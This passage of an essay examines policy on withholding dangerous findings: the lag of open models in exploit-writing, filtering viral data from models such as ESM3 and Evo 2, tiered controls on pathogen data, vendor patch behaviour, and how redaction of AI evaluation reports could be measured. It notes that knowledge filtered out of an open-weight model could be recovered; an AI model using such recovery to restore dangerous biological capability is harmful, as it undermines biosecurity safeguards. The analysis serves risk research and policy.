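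The lag is a rough guide to how long it makes sense to withhold a result that a model can easily reproduce. If the gap in hacking ability were eight months, withholding an exploit for two years would mostly inconvenience people who don't have a good open model. The guide is rough because these estimates combine many abilities, and a model might be three months behind in mathematics but a year behind in writing exploits. Someone must also think to run the new model on the right program and pay for the search. The lag could also lengthen if the developers of the best open models stopped publishing their weights.

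### Leaving pathogen data out of training

In biology, some developers try to keep a model from learning a dangerous capability by removing dangerous material from its training data. Researchers can test the effect of this filtering more directly than the effect of redacting a report, because they can compare filtered and unfiltered models or measure what a filtered model fails to do.

Early results show that leaving out data on viruses can make a model worse at tasks involving them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes two examples. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left out proteins from viruses, and it did noticeably worse on tests that involved viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which is trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. It then performed poorly at predicting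 how mutations affect viruses that infect people.

A low score on such a test does not guarantee a lasting barrier. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that knowledge developers had removed from an open-weight model could be recovered. They add that the model's predictions about viruses are still too weak and unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily, and that filtering has shown more promise in language models. So filtering seems to make a capability harder to obtain, mainly for people without the relevant skills, but a developer can't treat it as proof that the capability is gone.

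Filtering one model also leaves the data available for another developer to collect and use. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control access to the most worrying data before it becomes generally available. They propose five levels of control. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms. Qualified scientists could analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that had been checked.

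That is roughly the distribution system that did not exist when the H5N1 papers were ready for publication. It could delay experts as well as novices, because some of this data comes only from difficult laboratory work that few people can repeat. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply it to newly created data, since nobody can recall sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded. They also want the restrictions lifted for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when health researchers need the data most.

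Bloomfield and colleagues' plan assumes, as they acknowledge, that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the corresponding ability. Some models already predict how well a virus will spread or survive from its sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels would protect. If models get better at generalising this way, the levels would have to change. Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that add or remove one dataset at a time, to show which restrictions are worth the burden they place on ordinary research.

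### Do defenders use the time?

A delay helps only if somebody fixes something before it ends, and secrecy can reduce the pressure to do so. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how quickly vendors released patches in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that once a flaw was public, the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors.

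This supports setting a deadline, but not necessarily publishing at once, since the prospect of publication may have some of the same effect. The study compared flaws whose histories differed in many ways, and its data is from the early 2000s, when vendors were less used to outside reports. The vendors it covers could write a patch if they made it a priority, but an overloaded volunteer may not be able to.

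Anthropic's backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that maintainers' time is now the main constraint, so more weeks of secrecy would help only if somebody also paid for the repairs. Ablon and Bogart found that skilled developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit, and AI has since made that much faster. An attacker who rediscovers a flaw could easily have a working exploit before an overworked maintainer has read the report.

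Users also have to install the patch, as WannaCry showed. The equivalent work in biology can take far longer. The CDC waited two years just to receive the botulinum strain.

Whoever decides to withhold a result could be asked to state who will use the delay, what they will do, and how anyone will know when they have finished. For a software flaw, the answer can be a maintainer's name and a date. If a model can guide novices through laboratory work, the answer might be better filters on the model and closer screening of DNA orders. Without an answer, the delay may still hold back some attackers, but it is hard to say how long it should last.

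### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures what happens when a company redacts an evaluation report. They deal with individual software bugs, a whole model (GPT-2), and pathogen data used in training. Nobody has published an estimate of how much longer it takes an attacker to gain a capability when testers leave out their methods, or of how many attackers read such reports. There are also no figures for how often others rediscover flaws found by AI, or how often findings leak from a group of trusted partners.

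Some effects of withholding would be hard to measure. A company publishes each report once, so no one can compare the outcome with what would have happened if it had published the full text. Attackers do not announce what they have learned or where they learned it, and the absence of a catastrophe does not show that withholding worked, since a catastrophe may have been unlikely anyway.

Other parts would be fairly easy. Maintainers know how often someone else sends them a flaw that Anthropic has already reported. Those duplicates, combined with the dates in Anthropic's public ledger, would give a rediscovery rate for AI-found bugs, though it would again miss attackers who find a flaw and don't report it. AI companies could also compare their lists of unpublished flaws through a trusted third party and report how many they had in common.

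Researchers could test the effect of redaction itself using software flaws that everyone has already patched. They could give one group of security engineers the full report on a flaw and another group the redacted version, then measure how long each takes to write a working exploit in a sealed environment. Including both experienced engineers and beginners would show whom redaction delays. To measure whether redaction makes it harder for outsiders to judge the danger, the researchers could also ask independent experts who had read one version or the other how dangerous they thought the model was.
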